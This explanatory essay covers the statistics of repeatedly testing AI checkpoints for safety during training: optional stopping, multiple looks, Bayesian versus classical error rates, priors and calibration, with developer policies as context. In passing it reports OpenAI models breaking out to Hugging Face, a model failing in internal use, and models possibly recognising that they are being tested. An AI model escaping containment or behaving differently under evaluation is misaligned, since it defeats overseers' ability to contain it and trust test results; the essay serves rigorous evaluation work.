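# Repeated Safety Evaluation During AI Training: Multiplicity, Optional Stopping and Changes to the Tests

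## How and why models are tested repeatedly during training

A developer trains a large language model by using software to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. The model first learns to predict text. Then, in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks, often through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts. During training, the developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same run can behave quite differently because training continues between them.

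Evaluators test how a checkpoint behaves by running an evaluation suite on it. The suite consists of tasks and prompts, graders (people, programs or other models) that score the responses, and test settings, such as which tools the model can use. Some suites measure capability, meaning what the model can do when testers try their best to elicit it, e.g. whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended computer system. Others measure propensity, meaning how often the model misbehaves without being told to, e.g. by deceiving a user or working around a restriction.

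A capability score may understate what a model can do, whereas a propensity score can be too high or too low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under this policy, evaluators test capability with the model's most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and use tools) and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. OpenAI still treats any one round of such testing as a lower bound, because better techniques may later draw out more. A propensity score estimates how often a model behaves in a certain way across some population of situations, so it misleads when the test situations differ from the real ones or when the model behaves differently under test.

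Testing only the finished model would miss the harm that a model can do before its release. Employees use unreleased models for their work, and RL training often lets a model run code. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. Early results also give developers more time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI starts work on them once a model appears likely to cross a danger threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Repeated testing goes back at least to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024. Before the launch, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour) snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to its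 entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

### When developers test, and what a result can trigger

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared AI developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found timetables for evaluating models during training, before deployment and after deployment, and commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before its safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one such policy. The details vary between companies and change quickly.

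Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, sets a schedule for reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations involving highly capable models: when it has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a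 pause.

Earlier versions of the policy tied the timing of tests to the amount of training. In 2023 Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts gains in efficiency), including during a training run, and also every three months. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often.

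OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework before deploying it. These are automated tests with indicative thresholds, which are scores that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as signs of a dangerous capability. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it also selects a checkpoint during development and runs the tests on that. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. The group has discretion over when to ask for a deep dive. When it does, it is deciding to collect more data after seeing the results so far, which statisticians call optional stopping.

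Evaluation results can determine whether development continues. A model at OpenAI's "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In August 2026, preliminary evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model, led OpenAI to announce that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had not yet classified the model as Critical, but it paused all activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models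 intended for deployment. It was also delaying its largest planned RL run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, i.e. of the models behaving as intended, from smaller training runs and evaluations. Both the Astra results and the Hugging Face incident contributed to these decisions.

OpenAI went further on 28 September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The guidelines apply only to RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes, and they include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block a run. Several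 senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also agreed to give four outside organisations access to checkpoints and evaluation data, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

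European law also sets a timetable. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the Act and a Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do.

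Few of these decisions rest on a single number. OpenAI describes its threshold findings as holistic judgements on all the available evidence. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. A numerical rule therefore simplifies the real decisions, but it makes the possible errors easy to count.

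### A running example: harmful responses and a 5% limit

Suppose that a checkpoint gives a harmful response to a randomly drawn test prompt with some unknown probability θ, and that the developer accepts a checkpoint only if θ is no higher than 5%. Evaluators draw 200 prompts at random from a large pool, collect one response to each and count the harmful ones. The grader makes no mistakes, and the pool is a fair sample of the use that the developer cares about. (The same arithmetic serves for a capability test if θ stands for the share of dangerous tasks that the checkpoint completes.)

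The evaluators can make two kinds of error. A false clearance is declaring the checkpoint acceptable when θ is above 5%, and a false alarm is declaring it unacceptable when θ is 5% or less.

In classical statistics, evaluators choose a decision rule before the test and ask how often it would give the wrong answer over many repetitions. They start from a null hypothesis, a claim they reject only if the data are strong evidence against it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard for Astra resembles a null hypothesis that the model is dangerous. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that θ exceeds 5%, and rejecting it clears the checkpoint. A type I error means rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here is a false clearance. If a team instead took as its null hypothesis that the checkpoint is safe, its type I errors would be false alarms. Anyone reading a reported error rate of 5% therefore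 needs to know which null hypothesis the evaluators used.

Suppose the rule clears a checkpoint if at most 4 of the 200 responses are harmful. A checkpoint with θ just over the limit then passes about 2.6% of the time, and one with θ at 8% passes about 0.03% of the time. Allowing a fifth harmful response would raise the first figure to 6.2%, above the customary maximum of 5%. The strict rule also causes false alarms. A checkpoint with a true rate of 2%, well within the limit, fails 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% fails 5% of the time.

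A Bayesian evaluator instead assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ. The prior holds these probabilities before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each value of θ. For x harmful responses out of n it is proportional to

θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

With 4 harmful responses out of 200, the likelihood at θ = 2% is about 11 times the likelihood at θ = 5%. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to total 1 gives the posterior, which is the probability of each value of θ given the data.

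The results depend on the prior. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, so it puts the initial probability that the checkpoint is over the limit at 95%. Evaluators with experience of similar checkpoints might prefer a prior with density proportional to (1 − θ)¹⁸, which has a mean of 5% and puts that probability at 38%. The table gives the results under both priors.

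| Harmful responses out of 200 | Chance of so few or fewer if θ = 5% | Posterior probability that θ > 5%, uniform prior | Posterior probability that θ > 5%, favourable prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 12.1% | 7.5% |

Suppose the Bayesian evaluator clears a checkpoint whenever the posterior probability that it exceeds the limit is below 5%. Under the uniform prior, she makes the same decisions as her classical colleague, clearing a checkpoint with four harmful responses but not one with five. Under the favourable prior, she also clears a checkpoint with five. The numbers in the two middle columns are nearly identical but have different meanings. The classical figure is how often a checkpoint at the limit would do at least this well, while the Bayesian figure is the probability, given this result and this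 prior, that this checkpoint is over the limit.

### Four kinds of repetition

Evaluators who test again may be doing any of four things, and the consequences for θ differ.

Evaluators may collect more responses from the same checkpoint. The model's parameters don't change, so θ doesn't either, and the new responses are further evidence about θ, but only if the prompts are new. Ten responses to each of the original 200 prompts carry less information than one response to each of 2,000 new prompts, because a model tends to answer the same prompt in similar ways. A look is any occasion on which the evaluators inspect the results and could change a decision. Their stopping rule is whatever determines when they stop collecting responses, even if nobody has written it down.

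Running the same suite on a later checkpoint tests a different model, because training has changed the parameters. Three successive checkpoints have three rates, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Evaluators can learn about θ₃ from the second checkpoint's 200 responses only if they assume some connection between θ₂ and θ₃, e.g. that a short stretch of training rarely changes the rate by much. Anthropic's old schedule of a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute produced a series of this type, with a great deal of training between tests.

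Developers also run many different tests on a single checkpoint. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities, and its biological evaluations alone cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. Each suite has its own unknown rate and its own threshold. The chance of at least one wrong conclusion grows with the number of tests, a problem statisticians call multiplicity.

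Lastly, a developer may change a model because it failed and then test it again. OpenAI did something close to this in 2026 with a model built for long-running tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. In such a case, the evaluators are judging a new checkpoint with a new θ, and the earlier results helped shape both the checkpoint and its tests.

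### The question for a Bayesian evaluator

Suppose 6 of the first 200 responses in the running example are harmful, so the checkpoint does not pass. The evaluators then decide to draw another 200 prompts and find 4 more harmful responses, which makes 10 out of 400.

The classical evaluator's figure of 2.6% applied to a single test of 200 prompts. A second attempt gives a checkpoint another chance to pass by luck, so she needs a stricter rule to keep the overall rate of false clearance at the level she wanted. Her Bayesian colleague, using the uniform prior, reports that the probability of θ exceeding 5% has fallen from 12% to 0.9%. He would report the same 0.9% if the team had planned on 400 prompts from the start, because his posterior depends on the prior and the responses, not on the stopping rule.

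The 400 responses all came from one checkpoint with one θ, so the example doesn't show that a Bayesian evaluator can always look at the results as often as he likes without correcting for it. A developer tests a succession of checkpoints with many suites, changes the model after a failure, and revises the tests along the way. What, if anything, does a Bayesian evaluator need to correct for in that position?

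## What the Bayesian stopping-rule result guarantees

A Bayesian evaluator who tests a single checkpoint can leave the stopping rule out of the analysis. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but it relies on conditions that a testing programme can easily violate.

### Why the stopping rule cancels

Suppose the evaluators test one prompt at a time, record each response as harmful or harmless, and then either stop or continue. Their stopping rule may be deterministic, such as "stop after 200 responses", or the results so far may determine only the probability that they stop. Let sₖ be the probability that they stop after the k-th response, given the first k results. Under a deterministic rule, each sₖ is 0 or 1.

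To end up with a particular sequence of n responses, x of them harmful, the evaluators need the checkpoint to produce those responses in that order, which has probability θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. They also have to carry on after each of the first n − 1 responses and stop after the last. The probability of the whole record is therefore

θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ × c, where c = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ₋₁)sₙ.

The factor c can depend on the responses in any way, but θ doesn't appear in it. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of the record by the prior density p(θ) and divides by the total over all possible rates:

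posterior density of θ = p(θ) θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ c ÷ ∫ p(t) tˣ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˣ c dt.

Since c is the same for every rate, it comes outside the integral and cancels, leaving the same posterior as a test planned in advance to use exactly n prompts. This property is called stopping-rule invariance.

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) explains why the stopping rule cancels out. A stopping rule makes some results especially likely, such as those that only just cross a threshold. But it raises their probability by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same.

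Suppose two teams each get 4 harmful responses out of 200. One planned to test 200 prompts, and the other planned to test until the fourth harmful response, which happened to come at prompt 200. Under the first plan, the four harmful responses could have fallen anywhere, which allows 64,684,950 orders. Under the second, the last response had to be harmful, which leaves 1,293,699. The result is therefore 50 times as probable under the first plan at every value of θ, so both teams get the same posterior.

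A classical evaluator has to treat the two tests differently. Her earlier figure of 2.6%, the chance that a checkpoint at the limit does at least this well, applies only to the first plan. Under the second plan, the chance that such a checkpoint takes 200 or more prompts to give its fourth harmful response is 0.9%. The figures differ because each depends on results that could have happened but didn't, and the two plans allow different results.

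### Fifty-eight harmless responses

The algebra is simplest when no response is harmful. With a uniform prior, the posterior density after n harmless responses is (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ. The area under this curve above 5% is the probability that the checkpoint is over the limit:

P(θ > 5%) = 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

After 57 harmless responses this probability is 5.10%, and after 58 it is 4.85%. A Bayesian evaluator who requires a probability below 5% can therefore first clear the checkpoint after 58 responses. She reports 4.85% whether she planned on 58 prompts, recalculated the posterior after every response and stopped when it first fell below 5%, or ran out of money.

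The Bayesian evaluator needs 92 responses in total if one is harmful, and 123 if two are, before the probability that the checkpoint exceeds the limit falls below 5%. A classical evaluator with a fixed plan needs 59 harmless responses, because a checkpoint at the limit produces 58 in a row 5.10% of the time. If she also wants the option to continue testing after a harmful response, she needs a stricter rule.

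The number 58 depends on the prior. The favourable prior in the running example gives 0.95ⁿ⁺¹⁹, which falls below 5% after 40 harmless responses. Stopping-rule invariance means that each evaluator's answer is the same under any stopping rule, but evaluators with different priors can still disagree.

### The history of the result and the objection to it

Statisticians argued over this result for decades. *The likelihood principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) discusses it at length and traces it to George Barnard, who objected in the late 1940s to letting an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions. The statistician Leonard Savage heard the idea from Barnard in 1952 and later recalled being scandalised that anyone in the profession could propose something "so patently wrong". He changed his mind, and in 1963 he and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman told other psychologists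 that they could properly collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven". They extended the claim to data of any kind, including observations that are not independent, in a passage reproduced in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013).

Berger and Wolpert derive the stopping-rule result from the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about θ. Two likelihoods that differ only by a constant factor therefore provide the same evidence. The principle also applies to non-Bayesian methods, and most classical methods violate it.

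They give the example of a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations whose average lies two standard errors from zero. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average.) If she had always meant to stop at 100, the result is significant at the 5% level. If she would otherwise have taken another 100, it isn't, because a plan with two looks requires 2.18 standard errors. She takes the extra observations, and the average is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, but the statistician asks whether she would have gone on to a third batch. She says that depends on whether her grant is renewed, and he tells her he can't interpret her data until she finds out.

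Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, agreed in the discussion published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. He thought that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, the conclusion should reflect that.

Berger and Wolpert describe a case of this kind, which they credit to Armitage. An experimenter takes measurements with an unknown mean and a known spread, and stops as soon as their average is more than, say, three standard errors from zero. Even if the true mean is zero, chance fluctuations will eventually carry the average that far, so he is certain to stop. If a Bayesian with a flat prior then calculates a 95% interval for the mean, it will always exclude zero, so the experimenter has guaranteed that conclusion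 before collecting any data.

Berger and Wolpert reply that the problem comes from the flat prior. It gives no special probability to a mean of exactly zero, so a Bayesian who considers zero a serious possibility shouldn't use it. She should give zero some probability of its own. Suppose she gives it a probability of one half and spreads the rest over other values with a variance of 10, in units where a single measurement has variance 1. If the experimenter stops after 10,000 measurements with an average three standard errors from zero, her posterior probability for zero is 78%. She might also give zero more weight because the odd stopping rule makes her suspect that the experimenter believes the mean is zero. The rule would then affect her prior, but not what she learns from the data.

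This reply is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks a good test is one that a false claim would probably fail. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, restates that view. ("QRPs" are questionable research practices.) On this view, the relevant error rate in a sequential trial is the probability of reaching a significant result on at least one look. Its supporters accept sequential trials if the analysis accounts for the repeated looks. The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about whether assessing evidence should include considering how easily the procedure could have produced the same conclusion by mistake.

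The stopping rule cancels out only in the analysis of the data. Berger and Wolpert stress that an investigator still has to choose a good stopping rule, and that deciding when to stop is often the hardest part of the design. Stopping after five prompts gives a valid posterior, but it is too vague to be much use.

### Conditions for the cancellation

The formula θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ uses the same unknown θ for all n responses, so it is wrong under any stopping rule if training continues between the 100th response and the 101st.

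The analysis must also include all the data. Suppose 3 of a checkpoint's first 50 responses are harmful. The team decides that something was wrong with the set-up, starts again and reports only the 58 harmless responses that follow. The reported data give a 4.85% probability that the rate is over the limit, but all 108 responses give 20%. If the set-up really was faulty, the team can defend leaving out the first batch, but only for a reason that would have applied equally to a good result.

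The likelihood also has to be correct. If the responses aren't independent, it has to describe how they depend on each other. A formula that treats 58 responses to one prompt as 58 separate draws from the pool will give overconfident results under every stopping rule. So will a formula that assumes a perfect grader when the grader misses some harmful responses.

The prior must not depend on the sampling plan. If an evaluator uses different priors for a test of 200 prompts and a test that runs until the fourth harmful response, the same data can lead to different posteriors even though the likelihoods are proportional. Some widely used priors do depend on the sampling plan.

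Finally, the decision to stop may depend only on the recorded data and on matters unconnected with θ. Stopping because the money has run out meets this condition if the budget is unrelated to the model's behaviour. But suppose a manager has read reports of the checkpoint misbehaving in internal use, which the evaluators haven't seen, and she ends the test after 58 harmless responses. If she is three times as likely to stop at that point when the rate is above 5% as when it isn't, the factor c depends on θ and no longer cancels. The correct probability of being over the limit is then about 13%, not 4.85%. The evaluators can avoid the problem by including the reports in their analysis.

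### Three meanings of handling optional stopping

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, separate three things people mean when they say that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping: stopping-rule independence, calibration and frequentist robustness. They study tests that compare two hypotheses using a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

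Stopping-rule independence is the cancellation already described. It doesn't tell evaluators how often a posterior of 95% turns out to be right.

Suppose the two hypotheses start with even odds, and consider every record that would lead an evaluator to report odds of 3 to 1 in favour of one of them. Each record is three times as probable under the favoured hypothesis as under the other, so their combined probability is also three times as high under that hypothesis. Among experiments that end in this report, the favoured hypothesis is therefore true three times as often as its rival, which means the reported odds are calibrated. The argument works for any stopping rule, because it doesn't require the records to be the same length.

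The same reasoning applies to the 5% limit. If a million checkpoints had harmful-response rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as under the uniform prior, about 16,900 would give 58 harmless responses in a row, and about 820 of those, or 4.85%, would have rates above the limit. But real checkpoints don't come from a uniform distribution. If half of a developer's checkpoints have a rate of 2% and half a rate of 6%, then 8.2% of those that give 58 harmless responses are over the limit. The evaluator's 4.85% is correct on average over her prior but too low for this developer.

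Frequentist robustness means that a test rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than a set maximum, such as 5%, however the evaluators decide when to stop. Bayes factors give this guarantee when the null hypothesis is a single value. If the null is true, the Bayes factor against it averages 1 at whatever point testing stops. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. So an evaluator who rejects the null only when the Bayes factor against it reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true null.

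Suppose she compares a rate of exactly 5% with a rate of 1%. Each harmless response multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, so it passes 20 after 73 harmless responses in a row. A checkpoint whose rate is exactly 5% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 20, even if she checks after every response and sets no limit on the number of prompts. E-values extend this idea to more general hypotheses.

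In the running example, however, the null hypothesis covers every rate above 5%, not just one value. If the evaluator puts a prior over those rates, the bound holds for the chance of error averaged over that prior, but the chance of error at some rates can exceed the bound. Hendriksen and colleagues call this weaker guarantee "semi-frequentist".

Hendriksen and colleagues also argue that which guarantee matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. In exploratory work, stopping-rule independence and calibration are useful basic checks. In high-stakes work, such as a trial that decides whether a drug reaches the market, they think most researchers would want error guarantees that hold for every value in the null hypothesis. Researchers also tend to choose their priors partly for convenience, which makes a guarantee that holds only on average over the prior less reassuring. Clearing a potentially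 dangerous model looks much more like the drug trial than like exploratory work. A convinced Bayesian can reject the demand for guarantees that hold for every null value, and Hendriksen and colleagues acknowledge that they are inclined to think frequentist guarantees are important.

### Calibration when the true effect is fixed

Researchers who use Bayesian tests in psychology came to disagree about calibration. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder published a simulation to show that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. De Heide and Grünwald repeated his simulation and then varied the set-up in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2018).

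The simulation compares two hypotheses about measurements that have a standard deviation of 1. Under the null, their mean is 0. Under the alternative, a computer first draws the mean from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and then draws the measurements around it. With even prior odds, n measurements with average x̄ give posterior odds for the alternative of

exp[n²x̄² ÷ 2(n + 1)] ÷ √(n + 1).

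For example, ten measurements averaging 0.8 give odds of about 5.5 to 1. De Heide and Grünwald generated 20,000 sets of ten measurements under each hypothesis and grouped them by their posterior odds. In a group with odds of 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis should have produced about 3.5 times as many sets as the other. The observed ratios matched the calculated odds throughout.

In the version with optional stopping, each run continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or until it had 25 measurements. The ratios still matched. Calibration is a mathematical theorem in this setting, so a correct simulation could hardly have given a different result. The simulation does illustrate that the theorem averages over true means drawn from the prior, because the computer drew each true mean from the same prior used in the calculation.

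De Heide and Grünwald then changed that step, using a standard Bayesian test of whether a new fertiliser changes the average length of wheat. The test's default prior for the size of the effect is a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but gives far more probability to extreme values. When they drew the effects from this prior, the posterior odds were calibrated with and without optional stopping. They then fixed the true averages at 1 metre for the old fertiliser and 1.3 metres for the new one. The calculated odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but much further off when sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 measurements. In runs that stopped early, the calculated odds for an effect were on average well above the observed ones. Other fixed effects gave similar results.

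Rouder checked what they call prior calibration, meaning the odds are right on average over effects drawn from the prior. Strong calibration requires the odds to be right at each fixed value of the effect. The test had prior calibration but not strong calibration, and optional stopping made its miscalibration at fixed effects much worse.

This is consistent with the cancellation, because for any one record a badly chosen prior causes the same error in the posterior under every stopping rule. The stopping rule changes how often each record turns up. A run can reach 10 to 1 after a few measurements only if those measurements are extreme. Under the Cauchy prior, extreme measurements are strong evidence of an effect, because that prior makes large effects fairly probable. If the true effect is modest, such measurements are nearly as likely to occur by chance under the null. Optional stopping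 ends the test on exactly these records, before more data can correct the posterior.

De Heide and Grünwald found the same pattern in data closer to the running example, where each observation is a yes or a no. They simulated surveys asking 100 men and 100 women which of two parties they preferred. Under the null, half of each group preferred the Democrats, and under the alternative, 45% of men and 55% of women did. The calculated odds roughly agreed with the observed ones when the sample size was fixed, but not with optional stopping.

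### Default priors and the sampling plan

Many Bayesian tests use a default prior, which a textbook or software package supplies so that the analyst doesn't have to work out her own. The table uses De Heide and Grünwald's classification, which sorts default priors into types 0 to III by how they behave under optional stopping. A nuisance parameter is an unknown that appears in both hypotheses but isn't being tested, such as the spread of the measurements. An improper prior has infinite total probability, so nobody can draw values from it.

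| Type of default prior | Example | Behaviour under optional stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0: a special prior for certain nuisance parameters | Density proportional to 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ | Calibration holds at every fixed value of σ |
| I: a proper prior that ignores the design and the data | Cauchy prior for the size of an effect | Calibration holds on average over the prior but can fail badly at a fixed effect |
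| II: a proper prior that depends on the design or on part of the data | Jeffreys' prior for a success rate with a planned sample size | The analyst has no single prior to start from if the sample size is open |
| III: a prior that changes form with the stopping rule, or an improper prior outside type 0 | Jeffreys' prior when testing ends after a set number of successes | The posterior can depend on the stopping rule |

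No type 0 prior exists for the quantity being tested, so an evaluator who wants to know a checkpoint's harmful-response rate can't get strong calibration by choosing a better default prior.

Jeffreys' prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, shows how a default can bring the stopping rule back in. Its density is proportional to the square root of the information that the planned experiment is expected to yield about θ. For a rate, that information equals the expected number of responses divided by θ(1 − θ). If the team plans a fixed number of prompts, the density is proportional to

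1 ÷ √[θ(1 − θ)].

If the team plans to continue until it has seen r harmful responses, the expected number of responses is r/θ, which is larger when harm is rare. The density is then proportional to

1 ÷ [θ√(1 − θ)],

which is improper because it rises too steeply near zero. Now take 4 harmful responses out of 200 again. If the team had planned on 200 prompts, Jeffreys' prior leads to a 1.6% probability that the rate is above 5%. If it had planned to stop at the fourth harmful response, the figure is 0.9%. The stopping factor c has cancelled in both calculations, but the plan has changed the answer through the prior.

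Default priors for regression, which relates an outcome to one or more inputs, raise a similar problem. De Heide and Grünwald describe a researcher who has treated 20 of a planned 40 pots of seeds with different doses of fertiliser. She adds three pots and wants to see whether the results are already clear enough to stop. A popular default prior depends on the doses in the design, so her answer changes depending on whether she uses the prior for 23 pots or for 40, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

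An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing down one prior before testing and keeping it whatever the testing plan is. The uniform and favourable priors in the running example both preserve stopping-rule independence in this way, although neither gives strong calibration.

### The subjective Bayesian's reply

A subjective Bayesian, who treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, can answer most of these criticisms. If her prior describes what she believes about the checkpoint, it is the right prior for her to average over. She doesn't believe that the rate is exactly 6%, so she has no reason to judge her method by how it would perform at that rate. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1957 that such a person will not, on average, go wrong by ignoring the stopping rule. Rouder made a related complaint about critics who judge Bayesian statistics by frequentist standards.

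De Heide and Grünwald accept this reply from anyone who would bet according to their prior, but they doubt that many users of default priors would. Jeffreys' prior for a fixed sample size makes a success rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% about ten times as probable as a rate between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believed this prior should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior for testing, and most of them declined.

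Even sincere priors are imprecise, as Bruno de Finetti and Savage, the founders of modern subjective Bayesianism, both warned. De Finetti wanted analysts to check how small changes to the prior affect the results. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that results reached through optional stopping are more sensitive to such changes than results from a fixed sample.

Stopping at the first acceptable posterior tends to leave the evidence near the threshold, where the choice of prior can decide the outcome. For example, with a 5% limit on the rate of harmful responses, an evaluator with the favourable prior stops after 40 harmless responses, when her probability that the rate exceeds the limit first falls below 5%. From the same responses, a colleague with the uniform prior calculates a probability of 12%. If they had planned on 200 prompts and seen no harmful responses, both probabilities would have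 been below 0.01%, and the choice of prior would hardly have mattered. A developer that wants to stop early can guard against this problem by requiring the posterior to pass under every prior that its evaluators consider reasonable. With these two priors, it would have to wait for 58 harmless responses.

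## How repeated looks change the rate of wrong decisions

A stopping rule doesn't change what a given set of responses implies about θ, because it cancels out of the posterior. But it does change how often a team gets responses that lead it to the wrong decision. Suppose a checkpoint's rate stays fixed, and the evaluators use the uniform prior and recalculate the posterior after every response. They clear the checkpoint as soon as the posterior probability that θ exceeds 5% falls below 5%.

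### A look after every response

As before, clearance takes 58 responses if none is harmful, 92 if one is and 123 if two are. Suppose its true rate is 5%, or a hair above, so that clearing it is a mistake. The chance that it gives 58 harmless responses in a row is

0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%.

To pass at 92 instead, it has to give exactly one harmful response in the first 92. That response must be among the first 58, because otherwise the evaluators would already have cleared the checkpoint. There are 58 places where it could fall, so the chance is

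58 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹¹ = 2.7%.

To pass at 123, the checkpoint has to give its first harmful response within the first 58 prompts and its second within the first 92. Both fall within the first 58 in 1,653 arrangements, and the second falls between 59 and 92 in another 58 × 34 = 1,972. That makes 3,625 arrangements, and the chance is

3,625 × 0.05² × 0.95¹²¹ = 1.8%.

The cumulative chance of clearance is therefore 5.1% after 58 prompts, 7.8% after 92 and 9.7% after 123 (adding before rounding). The evaluators could next clear the checkpoint at 152 prompts with three harmful responses and at 180 with four, which brings the total to 11.0% and then 12.2%. If they had looked only once, after 200 prompts, they would have cleared it 2.6% of the time. With no limit on the number of prompts, they would be certain to clear it eventually, just as Armitage's experimenter was certain to stop.

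The table compares the two plans for checkpoints with other true rates. Both plans use the same prior, the same 5% threshold and at most 200 prompts.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of clearance, one look at 200 | Chance of clearance, a look after every response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% |
| 2% | 63% | 78% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| 6% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 8% | 0.03% | 1.2% |

With the extra looks, more of the acceptable checkpoints pass, and they pass sooner. More than half the time, a checkpoint with a rate of 1% passes after only 58 prompts. But the extra looks raise the chance of passing proportionally much more for checkpoints that should fail. The chance rises by about a quarter at a rate of 2%, but is nearly five times as high at the limit.

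### The same effect in simulated clinical trials

Medical statisticians have studied this problem more than anyone, because stopping a drug trial early can save money and lives. Declaring a drug effective corresponds to clearing a checkpoint, and declaring a useless drug effective corresponds to a false clearance.

In *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) simulated trials that collected up to 500 measurements of a treatment's effect, each with a standard deviation of 1. They stopped a trial and declared the treatment effective once the posterior probability of a positive effect passed 95%. They varied the number of equally spaced analyses from 1 to 500 and kept the threshold at 95%.

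With a weak prior (a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10), a useless treatment passed 5% of the time with one analysis, 17% with 10 and 40% with 500. The chance of detecting a modest real effect rose only from 80% to 93%. An uncorrected classical test gave the same figures, so the Bayesian analysis with this prior gave no protection against repeated looks. The figures match because, under a nearly flat prior, the posterior probability that the treatment doesn't work is almost equal to the classical p-value, which is the chance that a useless treatment would produce results at least this good.

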